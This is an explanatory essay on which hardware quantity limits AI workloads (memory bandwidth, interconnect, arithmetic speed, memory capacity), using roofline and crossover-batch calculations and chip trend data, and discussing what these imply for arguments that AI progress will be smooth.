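# Memory bandwidth, interconnect and arithmetic speed: which hardware quantity limits AI capability

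## What an AI chip supplies, and the argument from falling compute prices

An AI chip, or accelerator, is a processor that specialises in the parallel arithmetic used to train and run AI models. The best known are Nvidia's graphics processing units (GPUs), but Google designs its own tensor processing units (TPUs) and Amazon has its Trainium series. People in the industry usually describe these chips by their arithmetic speed. A floating-point operation, or FLOP, is a single multiplication or addition of decimal numbers, and FLOP/s is the number a chip can do in a second. Price-performance is a chip's FLOP/s divided by its price. This is the standard measure of cost-effectiveness, according to *What you need to know about AI chips* (2026), an overview from Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI hardware. Nvidia's H100 of 2022 cost six times as much as its P100 of 2016 but did seventeen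 times as much computation per dollar.

Forecasts of AI progress rely heavily on this number. But a chip can only do arithmetic on data that has reached its arithmetic units, and the memory and wiring that deliver the data have their own limits. Whether a forecaster can safely ignore those limits depends on whether a given job reaches one of them before it reaches the limit on arithmetic speed.

### Five hardware quantities

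A chip's arithmetic speed means little without the number format it applies to. *Trends in machine learning hardware* (Epoch AI, 2023) lists the H100 at about 990 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers and twice that on 8-bit ones. Both speeds are peak figures from a specification sheet, and real jobs do not reach them.

Memory capacity is the number of bytes a chip can hold. Memory bandwidth is the number of bytes per second it can move between that memory and its arithmetic units. Most accelerators use high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which consists of stacks of memory chips beside the processor in the same package. According to Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026), Nvidia's GB200 rack has 72 chips with a total of 13.4 terabytes of HBM and 576 terabytes per second of bandwidth. Each chip therefore has about 186 gigabytes of memory and takes about 23 milliseconds to read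 all of it once. In that time, its arithmetic units could perform more than 200 trillion operations on 4-bit numbers.

The last two quantities describe the interconnect, the links between chips. Interconnect bandwidth is the number of bytes per second that a chip can exchange with others. For the H100 it is 900 gigabytes per second over NVLink, Nvidia's own type of link, or a little over a quarter of the chip's memory bandwidth. The eight chips in one server can exchange data at that speed, but traffic that leaves the server usually goes through slower networks such as Ethernet or InfiniBand. Engineers call a set of chips that share the fastest links a scale-up group. An H100 server has eight chips in its group, and a GB200 rack has 72.

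Latency is the delay on every message, regardless of its size. A link with more bandwidth barely speeds up a message of a few kilobytes, because nearly all of its travel time is latency.

### From training to a single token

A language model consists mainly of its weights, billions of numbers arranged in layers, and it works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Training sets the weights. The chips run existing text through the model, measure how badly it predicted each next token, calculate which small change to each weight would reduce the error (the gradient), and adjust the weights. They repeat this for weeks. Thousands of chips share the work and must keep exchanging gradients and intermediate results. Google's 2022 model PaLM, for example, was trained on 6,144 chips.

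Inference means running the finished model with its weights frozen. It has two phases. In prefill, the chips process all the input tokens in parallel. In decode, they produce the output one token at a time, because each new token depends on the ones before it. For every token, in every layer, the model computes a key and a value, two lists of numbers that it uses when processing later tokens. These never change once computed, as Lockwood explains in a technical note on decode, so the system stores them in a KV cache and rereads them for each new token instead of recomputing them.

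Operators rarely serve one user at a time. With batching they run many requests through the model together, so that one reading of the weights serves everybody in the batch. The saving stops at the weights: every user brings a separate KV cache, as the Belgian chip research centre imec points out in *What is your GPU waiting for?*

Llama 3 405B, an open model from Meta with 405 billion weights, shows how each of the five quantities matters. Davies, Crago and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient LLM Inference*, model it on a generic chip with figures close to those of Nvidia's Blackwell generation: 96 gigabytes of memory, 4 terabytes per second of memory bandwidth, and 2.25 quadrillion operations per second on 8-bit numbers. Memory capacity is the first constraint, because at one byte per weight the model takes up 405 gigabytes and needs at least five such chips to hold it. Suppose the operator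 uses eight, and each holds a slice of every layer.

After prefill of one user's short prompt, the model generates the next token. Each chip moves its slice of the first layer's weights, and its part of the KV cache, from HBM into the small, fast memory next to the arithmetic units, which use each weight for one multiplication and one addition. Each chip produces only a partial sum, so the eight chips have to exchange results and add them up before continuing. Davies and colleagues assume three such exchanges per layer, at 200 nanoseconds each in a group this small, which makes 378 exchanges over the model's 126 layers. After the last layer, the model outputs a token, adds its keys and values (about a quarter of a megabyte) to the cache, and starts again from the first layer's weights.

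The time for one token follows from a simple formula. Chips can load the next weights while they compute with the current ones, so loading and computing overlap and only the longer of the two counts; the exchanges come on top:

time per token = max(arithmetic time, memory time) + communication delay

Reading 405 gigabytes at a combined 32 terabytes per second takes about 12.7 milliseconds. The arithmetic, 810 billion operations at 18 quadrillion per second, takes 0.045 milliseconds, and the exchanges add 0.08 milliseconds. The user gets roughly 80 tokens a second (Davies and colleagues compute 86 with a short context). The arithmetic units, whose speed FLOP/s measures, are busy less than one per cent of the time.

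If the operator spreads the model over 128 chips, the memory time falls to 0.8 milliseconds. But exchanges among that many chips take longer. The same authors assume 1.5 microseconds each, so 378 of them take almost 0.6 milliseconds. With sixteen times the hardware, the user's tokens arrive about nine times as fast. Because the messages are tiny, their delay matters and the bandwidth of the links hardly does. *Challenges and Research Directions for Large Language Model Inference Hardware* (Ma and Patterson, 2026) makes the same observation about decode in general, and contrasts it with training, where messages are large and supercomputer builders have rightly cared more about bandwidth.

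Prefill on the same eight chips, by contrast, is limited by FLOP/s. With a prompt of 8,000 tokens, the chips read the weights once for all the tokens, so the memory time is still around 13 milliseconds, while the arithmetic on the weights grows to about 360 milliseconds. Batching also increases arithmetic time relative to memory time in decode, though by less. With 32 users, the arithmetic on the weights rises to 1.4 milliseconds per step, while the time to read them stays the same. However, memory capacity limits batching when users have long documents. At 64,000 tokens of context, each user's cache takes nearly 16 gigabytes, and 32 such caches plus the weights no longer fit into the eight chips' 768 gigabytes.

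### The argument for smooth progress

Falling compute prices play a part in a long-running dispute about takeoff, the period in which AI goes from automating a small share of cognitive work to exceeding humans at nearly all of it. One side expects jumps. The other side expects a curve that people can see coming, and part of its case runs like this:

1. The FLOP/s that a dollar buys has risen smoothly for decades.
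2. The capability of AI systems depends smoothly on the compute that goes into them.
3. So AI progress should be smooth.

"Smooth" progress here means progress without discontinuities. AI Impacts' *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI* defines a discontinuity as an advance that lifts some measure well above its earlier trend, and measures its size by the number of years that progress at the old rate would have needed to get there. By AI Impacts' count, jumps worth more than about ten years are rare in the history of technology. AI Impacts adds that if the right algorithms already exist and developers only have to accumulate enough hardware to run them, the traditional expectation would be continuous progress, though some people argue the opposite.

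A good deal of data supports the price premise. According to Epoch AI, performance per dollar has doubled roughly every two and a half years since the early 2010s, though over shorter spans it grows "in spurts" as buyers move to a new generation of chips. The premise also fits a broader expectation that technology improves gradually. Astral Codex Ten's *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* presents AI researcher Paul Christiano's gradualist position partly as an appeal to precedent: individual technologies have usually improved along smooth curves, and even the Industrial Revolution is hard to find in a chart of British GDP.

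The main support for the capability premise is neural scaling laws, which *Memory Is All You Need* (2024) summarises as the empirical finding that models get better as developers increase model size, data and computation. The slides *What does a compute centric perspective say about AI takeoff speeds?* make the stronger claim that "effective compute" in training determines an AI's capability. Effective compute is physical compute multiplied by a factor for better software. In the version that the grant-making foundation Open Philanthropy published, one FLOP with 2025 software may be worth ten with 2020 software.

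One well-known objection is that there could still be a jump even if both premises are true. Boats may improve steadily, but one will still reach the next island for the first time on a particular day. AI Impacts replies that if people see a large prize just beyond a threshold, they will spend more to reach it early, until the extra cost offsets much of the gain. The group acknowledges that this reply is theoretical. Whether or not the reply is right, the objection is about how capability leads to consequences, so it would be just as strong if everyone measured hardware perfectly.

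### Where the metric enters

Trouble with the metric starts earlier, in the word "compute", which does not mean quite the same thing in the two premises. The price premise is about FLOP/s on offer. The capability premise is about operations that a model has actually received. For a training run, the two are related as follows:

training compute = money spent × FLOP/s per dollar × running time × utilisation

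Utilisation is the share of its peak speed that a chip achieves in actual use. In *The case for more fine grained tracking of compute for AI* (2026), Shafiq and Biewer put it at 35 to 50 per cent for well-tuned work and as low as 10 to 20 per cent for other work. The price premise covers only one of the four factors. Money, another factor, could jump. The forum post *Short timelines and slow, continuous takeoff as the safest path to AGI* lists sudden inflows of capital and advances in computing technology as ways the supply of compute might rise discontinuously.

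Memory and interconnect affect a chip's performance through utilisation. In the Llama example, if a new chip had twice the arithmetic speed but the same memory and price, its price-performance, measured in FLOP/s per dollar, would double. The lone user would still get about 80 tokens a second, because the chip already finishes the arithmetic in less time than it takes to read the weights. If the new chip had twice the memory bandwidth instead, its price-performance would stay the same, but the tokens would arrive almost twice as fast. An 8,000-token prefill would run almost twice as fast on the first chip and gain little from the second. A chart of FLOP/s per dollar can therefore be accurate but still a poor guide to what a dollar buys for a particular job.

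### Level, rate and shape

How much this matters depends on the kind of error. Let C be the FLOP/s that a dollar buys in a given year, and let U be the useful work it buys on some job, measured for example in tokens per second. A forecaster who looks only at C ignores their ratio, r = U/C.

If r stays constant over the years, the forecaster can be wrong only about the level of capacity, which makes milestones come earlier or later than predicted. With price-performance doubling every two and a half years, a forecaster who assumes twice the true r will predict milestones two and a half years too early, and one who assumes four times the true r will predict them five years too early. Errors of level also distort comparisons between chips, and replacing FLOP/s with another single number doesn't fix this. Shafiq and Biewer give the example of Groq's inference chip, which has no HBM. It would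 be rated at zero in a comparison of HBM bandwidth, even though it moves data at 150 terabytes per second from on-chip memory.

If r rises or falls steadily, the forecaster gets the growth rate wrong. *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* (Li, 2026) estimates that the world's capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year in which its arithmetic capacity grew 2.6-fold. The estimate uses an index, introduced in *Changing how we measure AI chip inference performance* (Li, 2026), that includes memory and communication between chips as well as FLOP/s. If that gap lasted three years, a count of FLOP/s would understate the total growth by a factor of more than five. For jobs limited by memory, the same count overstates growth when memory improves more slowly than arithmetic.

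A takeoff can be fast without being discontinuous, though people often treat the two as the same. Astral Codex Ten's *Davidson On Takeoff Speeds* compares AI progress to the face of Mount Everest, which is steep even though each point is only slightly higher or lower than the one next to it. A steady drift in r can make progress faster or slower than the price curve suggests, but it cannot make progress discontinuous. The conclusion that progress will be smooth therefore holds even if the estimated rate is wrong, though that error may matter a lot to people who have to prepare.

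The shape of the curve changes only if r changes unevenly. A new type of chip that removes a bottleneck all at once could make r jump, and Shafiq and Biewer warn that forecasts fitted to a single family of chips may miss such jumps. The effect is milder when arithmetic has been the limit for years and memory bandwidth, which grows more slowly, becomes the limit instead. Useful work per dollar then grows at the slower rate, so the curve bends but does not jump.

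## Finding which resource limits a computation

An engineer can usually tell which hardware quantity limits a job from the chip's specification sheet and a rough count of the job's operations and the bytes it moves. The usual tool is the roofline model. *Roofline* (Williams, Waterman and Patterson, 2009) proposed it to help programmers find bottlenecks on a confusing variety of new processors, even if it could not predict exact running times.

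### The roofline and the ridge point

Suppose a job performs F operations and moves Q bytes between the chip and its main memory. A chip with a peak speed of P operations per second needs at least F/P seconds for the arithmetic. With a memory bandwidth of M bytes per second, it needs at least Q/M seconds to move the data. If the two overlap perfectly, the job takes as long as the slower one. Dividing F by that time gives the highest speed the job can reach:

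attainable FLOP/s = min(P, M × F/Q)

The ratio F/Q is the job's arithmetic intensity, the number of operations per byte moved. On a graph of speed against intensity, the memory limit is a slope and the arithmetic limit is a flat line, so together they look like a roof. Q counts only traffic to and from main memory, so in this model, reusing data from the chip's small on-chip memory takes no time.

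The slope meets the flat line at an intensity of P/M, the ridge point. To the left of it, memory bandwidth limits the job, and to the right of it, arithmetic does. For the H100, Nvidia lists 3.35 terabytes per second of bandwidth and 1,979 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers. An asterisk beside the second figure says that it assumes sparsity, a fixed pattern of zeros in the weights. Ordinary dense arithmetic runs at half that speed, so the ridge point is

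989 trillion ÷ 3.35 trillion ≈ 295 operations per byte.

Anyone who misses the asterisk will put it at 591.

Adding arithmetic speed to a chip without adding bandwidth moves the ridge point to the right. Williams and colleagues compare two AMD processors that used the same memory. The newer one had slightly more than four times the peak speed, which raised the ridge point from 1.0 to 4.4 operations per byte. Programs with an intensity below 1.0 gained nothing from the upgrade.

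### Two multiplications on an H100

Most of a language model's arithmetic is multiplication by weight matrices. Multiplying an 8,192 by 8,192 matrix of 16-bit weights by another matrix of the same size takes about 1.1 trillion operations. The chip reads two matrices and writes a third, moving 403 megabytes in total, so the intensity is about 2,700 operations per byte, nine times the ridge point. The arithmetic takes 1.1 milliseconds and the memory traffic takes 0.12. The roofline therefore allows the job to run at peak arithmetic speed, but in practice H100s usually reach 80 to 85 per cent of peak, according to *All About Rooflines*, a chapter of *How To Scale Your Model*, an online textbook that Google DeepMind researchers published in 2025.

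When a model decodes for one user, it multiplies the same weights by a single vector. This takes only 134 million operations, but the chip still has to read the whole 134-megabyte weight matrix, so it does one operation per byte. At that ratio, the H100 can do at most 3.35 trillion operations per second, or 0.34 per cent of its peak. Reading the weights takes 40 microseconds, and the arithmetic takes about 0.14 microseconds.

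The difference lies in reuse. In the first job the chip uses every weight 8,192 times, and in the second only once.

### The crossover batch

Batching increases reuse, and the roofline shows how much of it a chip needs. Let a model have n weights of b bytes each, and let B be the number of tokens that it processes together. The arithmetic takes 2nB/P seconds, at two operations per weight for each token. Reading the weights takes nb/M seconds, whatever the batch. The two times are equal at the crossover batch:

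B* = P × b / (2 × M)

The size of the model cancels out. For an H100 with 16-bit weights, B* is about 295 tokens. For Google's TPU v5e, the textbook gives 240. If an operator stores the weights in 8 bits but still computes in 16, the chip reads half as many bytes and the H100's B* falls to about 148. If the arithmetic also moves to 8 bits, the chip computes twice as fast and B* returns to about 295.

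B counts tokens, whether they come from one user or many. A single 300-token prompt is therefore enough to make arithmetic the limit in prefill. In decode, each user contributes one token per step, so reaching that limit takes about 300 simultaneous users. Splitting the model over more chips does not lower this number, because it raises arithmetic speed and memory bandwidth by the same factor.

Mixture-of-experts models need far larger batches. Such a model divides part of each layer into many separate blocks of weights, called experts, and sends each token through only a few of them. The arithmetic per token depends on the active weights alone. But the tokens in a large batch scatter over all the experts, so the chips end up reading nearly the whole model at every step. The crossover rises accordingly:

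B* = P × b / (2 × M) × (total weights / active weights)

DeepSeek V3, an open model, activates about 37 billion of its roughly 700 billion weights per token, according to the blog post *Entries for July 14, 2026* (2026). The ratio of total to active weights is about 19, so on H100s with 16-bit weights, the limit changes from memory bandwidth to arithmetic speed at a batch of around 5,600 tokens.

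*MoE Decoding Is Two Different Workloads*, a blog post about a ByteDance paper, gives a smaller example. On Nvidia's older A100, a dense model reaches the crossover at 156 users. Mixtral 8x22B sends each token to two of its eight experts, so with 156 users the average expert receives only 39 tokens and its arithmetic runs at 25 per cent of peak. The operator would need 624 users to reach the crossover.

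### Why long contexts can rule out a crossover

So far the calculation covers only weights. Each user has a separate KV cache, so doubling the batch doubles the cache traffic. *AI Hardware Accelerators for Large Language Models* (Patel and Singh, 2026) points out that attention, the part of the model that reads the cache, therefore stays bandwidth-bound at any batch size. By the paper's figures, one user's cache for Llama 2 7B would take up 68.7 gigabytes at 128,000 tokens, compared with 13.4 for the weights. The newer Llama 3 8B shares its stored keys and values between parts of the attention calculation, so its cache would take up 17.2 gigabytes.

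This sharing raises the intensity of attention, but not enough to make arithmetic speed the limit. Llama 3 405B uses each stored number sixteen times per new token, or about 32 operations per byte with an 8-bit cache. The generic chip on which Davies and colleagues modelled it has a ridge point of about 560. At 64,000 tokens of context, each extra user adds about 1.3 trillion operations and 16 gigabytes of reading, so the intensity of the whole step cannot rise much above 80, however many users the operator adds. On this chip, the model has a crossover batch only for contexts shorter than about 6,000 tokens.

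For a batch of 32 at long context, Davies and colleagues calculate about 42 operations per byte for Llama 3 405B and 90 for DeepSeek V3. DeepSeek V3 probably comes out higher, despite being a mixture-of-experts model, because its attention design compresses the keys and values into a much shorter list. *Rethinking LLM Inference Bottlenecks* (2025) argues that this shrinks the cache enough to allow much larger batches.

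### Links, delays and capacity

Interconnect bandwidth sets a third limit on computing speed, equal to the link's bandwidth times the operations performed per byte sent. In the textbook's example, two TPUs multiply a batch of B vectors, each D numbers long, by a D × F weight matrix. Each chip takes half of the D rows, computes a partial result for the whole output, and sends it to the other chip. Each chip therefore performs B × D × F operations and sends 2 × B × F bytes, or D/2 operations per byte sent. With 197 trillion FLOP/s per chip and a link of 45 gigabytes per second, arithmetic is the limit only above about 4,380 operations per byte, which requires D to be above roughly 8,755.

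The batch size cancels out because a larger batch lengthens the arithmetic and the message equally. Batching can compensate for slow memory, but here it doesn't help with a slow link. Wider matrices would. Aleph Alpha's *DeepSeek Inference Theoretical Model* (2025) finds that arithmetic, memory bandwidth or link bandwidth may limit the speed of the same model, depending on the batch size, the number of GPUs and their connection speed.

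Latency has no place on the graph and goes in as a fixed cost, as it did in the formula for a single token. If a job sends S bytes over a link of bandwidth L, in k successive messages with a delay of d each, then

time = max(F/P, Q/M, S/L) + k × d

Taking the maximum of the three times assumes that arithmetic, memory traffic and link traffic overlap completely. If they don't overlap at all, the total time is the sum of the three, which is at most three times the maximum.

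Unlike the other limits, memory capacity is a threshold. If the weights and caches fit, more capacity does not speed up the current batch. If they don't fit, the operator has to add chips, serve fewer users or move data to much slower memory. On the eight chips of the earlier example, Llama 3 405B leaves room for about 22 users at 64,000 tokens each, so a batch of 300 would not fit, however fast the chips are.

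Zhao and Liu (2026), in *Heterogeneous Computing*, therefore propose measuring the bytes of memory each request needs, alongside intensity. This number grows quickly with coding agents, whose contexts can reach 300,000 tokens and sometimes pass a million. Zhao and Liu also note that systems generating text often use little of their arithmetic and little of their bandwidth at the same time, which they attribute to limited memory capacity. Limited capacity explains the idle arithmetic, because it keeps batches small, but it explains the idle bandwidth less well. A chip with a small batch must still read the whole model at every step, and under the roofline model it could do so at full speed.

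### Why fast chips fall short of the roofline

The roofline is only an upper bound. Williams and colleagues drew lower "ceilings" beneath it for programs that lack some optimisation. One of their AMD machines read memory at 15 gigabytes per second with fully tuned code, but at 4.8 when the code ignored which processor each piece of memory was attached to. Ten years later, in their talk *Performance Analysis of GPU-Accelerated Applications using the Roofline Model* (2019), Yang and Williams told programmers to check first whether their program was in the "throughput-limited regime".

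Single-user decode on a fast GPU often isn't. Chen (2026), in *Memory-Bound but Not Bandwidth-Limited*, timed it on four Nvidia GPUs whose bandwidths differ by a factor of eleven. He ran three models of seven to eight billion weights at 16 bits, with contexts from 2,048 to 16,384 tokens. Four of the 48 combinations ran out of memory. For each of the others he took the median of 30 steps after a warm-up and compared it with the memory floor, the time that reading the weights and cache would take at the advertised bandwidth. These are the results for the model Qwen-2.5-7B at the shortest context:

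| GPU | Peak bandwidth (GB/s) | Memory floor (ms) | Measured step (ms) | Share of peak bandwidth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| L4 | 300 | 51.2 | 63.2 | 81% |
| L40S | 864 | 17.8 | 24.6 | 72% |
| A100 | 2,039 | 7.5 | 24.2 | 31% |
| H100 | 3,350 | 4.6 | 17.0 | 27% |

The H100 has eleven times the bandwidth of the L4 but produces tokens only 3.7 times as fast. The A100 barely beats the L40S.

Chen attributes this to a fixed overhead outside the GPU. A GPU runs a model as a series of small programs called kernels, and the host computer's processor has to launch each one. Qwen needs about 283 launches per token. The L4 takes so long to read the weights that the launches hardly affect its speed, whereas the H100 finishes each kernel quickly and then waits for the next.

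To test this, Chen used CUDA Graphs, an Nvidia feature that records the sequence of kernels once and replays it with a single launch. He decided beforehand that a speed-up below about 1.15 times on the H100, or above that on the L4, would count against his explanation. The H100 ran 1.26 times as fast, averaged over ten sessions, and the L4 ran 1.03 times as fast.

The experiment shows that launch overhead contributes to the gap, but not that it accounts for most of it. In those ten sessions, replay cut the H100's average step from 14.8 to 11.8 milliseconds, removing about three of the ten milliseconds above the 4.6-millisecond floor. One of Chen's diagrams attributes 11 milliseconds of the step to launches, which is hard to reconcile with that result.

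Part of the remainder probably comes from the gaps between kernels. *ForgeMegakernel* (2026) explains that even during a replay, the memory system has to finish one kernel's work before the next can make progress, so the flow of weights keeps stopping and starting. Some programmers avoid this by fusing the whole step into one "megakernel". One hand-written megakernel reaches 74 to 78 per cent of the H100's bandwidth on the only model it supports. Most of the bandwidth is therefore usable, at least for that model, and software causes much of the shortfall in Chen's test.

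The memory floor can also be wrong because it leaves out relevant work. Mistral-7B's floor on the L4 rises by only 13 per cent between the shortest and the longest context, but the measured time more than doubles, from 67 to 157 milliseconds. The number of launches doesn't grow with context, so launches cannot explain the increase. Chen suggests that the arithmetic of attention, which his floor omits, becomes significant on such a small chip.

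Predictions based on byte counts can also be wrong. Compressing Qwen's weights to 4 bits should have cut the L4's step from 62 milliseconds at 16 bits to about 13, but the step took 59 milliseconds with one software library and 17 with another.

These measurements cover small models, one cloud provider and mostly a single user. With four users on the H100, the gain from CUDA Graphs falls to 11 per cent at the shortest context and 4 per cent at the longest, because each launch starts more work. Popular serving programs such as vLLM and SGLang also replay graphs by default. The 27 per cent figure therefore applies poorly to a busy data centre, but it is relevant to a robot or personal assistant that has to answer one user at a time.

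## How fast arithmetic, memory and interconnect have each improved

For a fixed number format, the crossover batch rises whenever chipmakers raise arithmetic speed faster than memory bandwidth. They have mostly done so over the past few decades, and engineers call the widening gap the memory wall.

*AI and Memory Wall* (Gholami, Yao and colleagues, 2024) quotes a 1990 warning by the computer scientist John Ousterhout that memory bandwidth was not keeping up with processors. It credits William Wulf and Sally McKee with coining the term "memory wall" in 1995. The argument, roughly as the paper gives it, supposes a processor that does one operation per clock cycle, finds 80 per cent of its data in a small, fast cache and fetches the other 20 per cent from main memory. One operation in five then needs a fetch, so if a fetch takes more than five cycles, memory cannot keep up, and a faster processor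 will not finish the job any sooner. Processors and memory were both improving exponentially, but processors were improving faster, so the gap between them was also growing exponentially.

That example is about the delay of a single fetch. People now use the term for bandwidth and capacity as well.

### Two estimates per chip

Gholami and colleagues also fitted a trend line to each quantity, using server hardware from 1998 onwards. Over 20 years, peak arithmetic speed rose about 60,000-fold (3.0 times every two years), memory bandwidth 100-fold (1.6 times) and interconnect bandwidth 30-fold (1.4 times).

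Epoch AI's 2023 study used 47 accelerators from 2010 to 2023 and compared them with 1,948 other GPUs. It measured all arithmetic speeds on 32-bit numbers. Resampling the data 1,000 times, to see how much the results depended on particular chips, gave doubling times of 2.1 to 2.6 years for arithmetic, 3 to 5 years for memory bandwidth and 3 to 6 years for memory capacity. The table shows the central estimates from both studies as doubling times.

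| Quantity, per chip | Gholami and colleagues | Epoch AI, 2010–2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Peak arithmetic | 1.3 years | 2.3 years |
| Memory bandwidth | 2.9 years | 4.1 years |
| Memory capacity | 2 years | 4 years |
| Interconnect bandwidth | 4.1 years | no rate given |

The studies agree that arithmetic improved fastest, but disagree on how much faster. The ridge point doubles about every 2.2 years at the first set of rates and takes more than five years to double at the second.

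Most of the disagreement is about arithmetic. At Epoch's rate, chips would have become about 400 times faster in 20 years, while Gholami and colleagues report a 60,000-fold gain. Their baseline is the R10000, a general-purpose processor of the 1990s, so their trend includes the switch to specialised parallel chips. It probably also includes the switch to shorter number formats, since they credit 16-bit arithmetic with a more than tenfold gain.

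The evidence on interconnect is thinner. PCI Express, the standard connection inside a server, went from 32 gigabytes per second in 2011 to 128 in 2023 by Epoch's count, doubling every six years. Nvidia's NVLink is much faster, but it has also improved more slowly than arithmetic. GMI Cloud's *How to Evaluate AI Inference Platform Performance in 2026* lists 600 gigabytes per second for the A100 and 900 for the H100, a 50% increase, while 16-bit arithmetic speed tripled between the two chips. Bandwidth per chip also leaves out the growth of the scale-up group from eight chips to 72, which may matter more to a large model than the speed of each link.

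### What shorter numbers contribute

Part of the past improvement that both studies describe cannot happen again, and Nvidia's 2017 V100 shows why. According to Epoch AI's list of peak speeds, it does 16 trillion operations per second on 32-bit numbers and 31 trillion on 16-bit ones. Halving the length of the numbers roughly doubles the speed because shorter numbers need less circuitry. The V100 also has tensor cores, which are circuits built for multiplying matrices, and with these it reaches 120 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers.

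These two changes together account for much of the quoted progress. From the P100 of 2016 to the H100 of 2022, speed rose about sixfold on 32-bit numbers and 47-fold on 16-bit numbers, counting the H100's tensor cores. Epoch AI found that, across the chips in its 2023 study, 16-bit tensor arithmetic ran about eight times as fast as ordinary 32-bit arithmetic on the same chip, and 8-bit about thirteen times. An eightfold gain equals about seven years of progress at one doubling every 2.3 years.

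Epoch AI's current figures show a similar split. Arithmetic speed per chip on 16-bit numbers grows by 36 per cent a year, again doubling every 2.3 years. Machine-learning performance per chip, including the newer formats, has grown about 60 per cent a year since 2015, according to Epoch AI's overview. The difference is only a rough measure of what formats and tensor cores added, because growth rates depend on which chips are included. When Epoch AI introduced its hardware database, it put the growth in raw operations at just 20 per cent a year.

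Shorter number formats benefit developers whose models work well with them. But common formats have already shrunk from 32 bits to 8 or 4, and there is little or no room to go further, according to Epoch's overview.

Shorter numbers also let memory deliver more numbers per second, although a chart of bytes per second doesn't show it. An H100 moves 3.35 terabytes per second whatever the format, which is about 0.8 trillion 32-bit numbers or 3.4 trillion 8-bit ones. A chart that compares operations per second with bytes per second therefore counts the benefit of shorter numbers for arithmetic but not for memory, which exaggerates the memory wall. Tensor cores sped up arithmetic but not memory, so the part of the gap they opened is real.

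### From the A100 to the B200

The crossover batch avoids the problem with units because it accounts for the bytes per weight. The next table gives the crossover batch for four Nvidia chips, assuming that the weights are stored in the format the chip computes in. The 16-bit speeds come from Epoch AI, the A100's bandwidth from GMI Cloud, and the other bandwidths and the B200's 4-bit speed from SemiAnalysis' *AI Chips for LLM Inference*.

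| Chip and format | Peak arithmetic (trillion operations/s) | Memory bandwidth (TB/s) | Ridge point (operations per byte) | Crossover batch (tokens) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A100, 16-bit | 310 | 2.0 | 155 | 155 |
| H100, 16-bit | 990 | 3.35 | 295 | 295 |
| H100, 8-bit | 1,980 | 3.35 | 591 | 295 |
| H200, 16-bit | 990 | 4.8 | 206 | 206 |
| B200, 16-bit | 2,200 | 8.0 | 275 | 275 |
| B200, 4-bit | 9,000 | 8.0 | 1,125 | 281 |

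From the A100 to the H100, arithmetic speed more than tripled while memory bandwidth rose by two thirds. The crossover batch size, above which arithmetic rather than bandwidth limits speed, therefore nearly doubled. This matches the long-run trend of arithmetic speed growing faster than memory bandwidth.

The crossover batch stayed roughly flat from the H100 to the B200, at about 295 and 281, because Nvidia raised bandwidth 2.4-fold and 16-bit arithmetic 2.2-fold. If it had again raised bandwidth by only two thirds, the B200's crossover would have been close to 400. The B200's 4-bit format does not explain the flat result, because reducing the precision of the weights and the arithmetic together leaves the crossover batch unchanged, as the two H100 rows show.

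The ridge point almost quadrupled between the H100 at 16 bits and the B200 at 4 bits, but memory has not fallen much further behind for reading weights, because each weight now takes up a quarter as many bytes. Whether it has for the KV cache depends on the precision the operator chooses, since shrinking the weights to 4 bits does not reduce the time needed to read a cache that stays at 8 or 16.

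The H200 is an exception. It has the same arithmetic speed in FLOP/s as the H100 but 43 per cent more bandwidth, so its crossover batch is almost a third lower.

These four chips show that the gap between arithmetic speed and memory bandwidth grows unevenly, and that chip designers can stop it from growing for a generation by choosing to spend on memory. But four chips from one company are too few to conclude that the gap will no longer be a problem.

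### The world's stock of chips

The rates above are per chip, but the world's total capacity also grows as buyers order more chips, each of which adds arithmetic, memory and links. Epoch AI's sales estimates imply that Nvidia sold about 174,000 AI chips in the last quarter of 2022 and 1.03 million in the third quarter of 2025. Quarterly sales rose almost sixfold, while the arithmetic speed of the average chip rose about fivefold.

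Totals across all AI chips are growing much faster than performance per chip. According to Epoch AI, the AI chips shipped from 2022 onwards can together move about 70 million terabytes per second to and from their memory, and this total is growing 4.1-fold a year. Epoch AI estimates that computing capacity is growing 3.3-fold a year, with a 90 per cent interval of 2.7 to 4.1. Taken at face value, these figures show memory bandwidth growing faster than arithmetic, the reverse of the usual order.

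To estimate the bandwidth, Epoch AI multiplied the number of each type of chip shipped each quarter by that chip's bandwidth, for the five largest designers. Nvidia's H100 and H200 were the hardest to count because the company's accounts combine them. Epoch modelled the changeover from the H100 to the H200 as an S-shaped curve and fitted it to six pieces of public evidence, such as a report that the H200 would become Nvidia's main product in late 2024. It estimates that the H200's share rose from about 5 per cent in the second quarter of 2024 to 85 per cent three quarters later. When Epoch varied the specifications of chips that come in several versions, the total stayed between 68 and 75 million terabytes per second, and the growth rate between 4.0 and 4.5.

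A change in the mix of chips could, in principle, produce the reversal. Epoch counts compute in H100-equivalents, based on each chip's peak 8-bit speed. An H200 counts as one H100 but has 43 per cent more memory bandwidth, so the switch from H100s to H200s raised the bandwidth of each chip sold without raising the compute count. For the H20, which Nvidia made for China under US export rules, the company cut arithmetic speed far more than memory. Epoch estimates that Nvidia sold about 1.5 million H20s in 2024 and 2025, which together count as only about 220,000 H100s.

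However, the two growth rates measure different things. The 4.1 is for a running total that starts in 2022, while the 3.3 is a trend in quarterly sales. A running total that starts from zero grows quickly at first, whatever it counts. Adding up Epoch's quarterly figures gives a comparable total for compute, which grew 4.4-fold a year, from about 280,000 H100-equivalents at the end of 2022 to 16.5 million at the end of September 2025. Data for Amazon, AMD and Huawei only begin in 2024, which inflates that rate somewhat. For Nvidia and Google alone, the total grew 4.1-fold a year, the same rate as for bandwidth.

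Nvidia's sales suggest the usual order, with arithmetic improving faster than memory bandwidth. In the last quarter of 2022, most of the AI chips it sold were still A100s or A800s, the version for China, and the average chip had about 2.25 terabytes per second of bandwidth. Even if every chip it sold in the third quarter of 2025 had matched the B200's 8 terabytes per second, the average would have risen less than fourfold, compared with about fivefold for arithmetic. The H200 and H20 slowed the shift towards arithmetic but did not reverse it over the whole period. The data therefore support a weaker claim than the headline rates suggest. Chip purchases have made the world's total bandwidth grow about as fast as its total compute, and much faster than bandwidth per chip.

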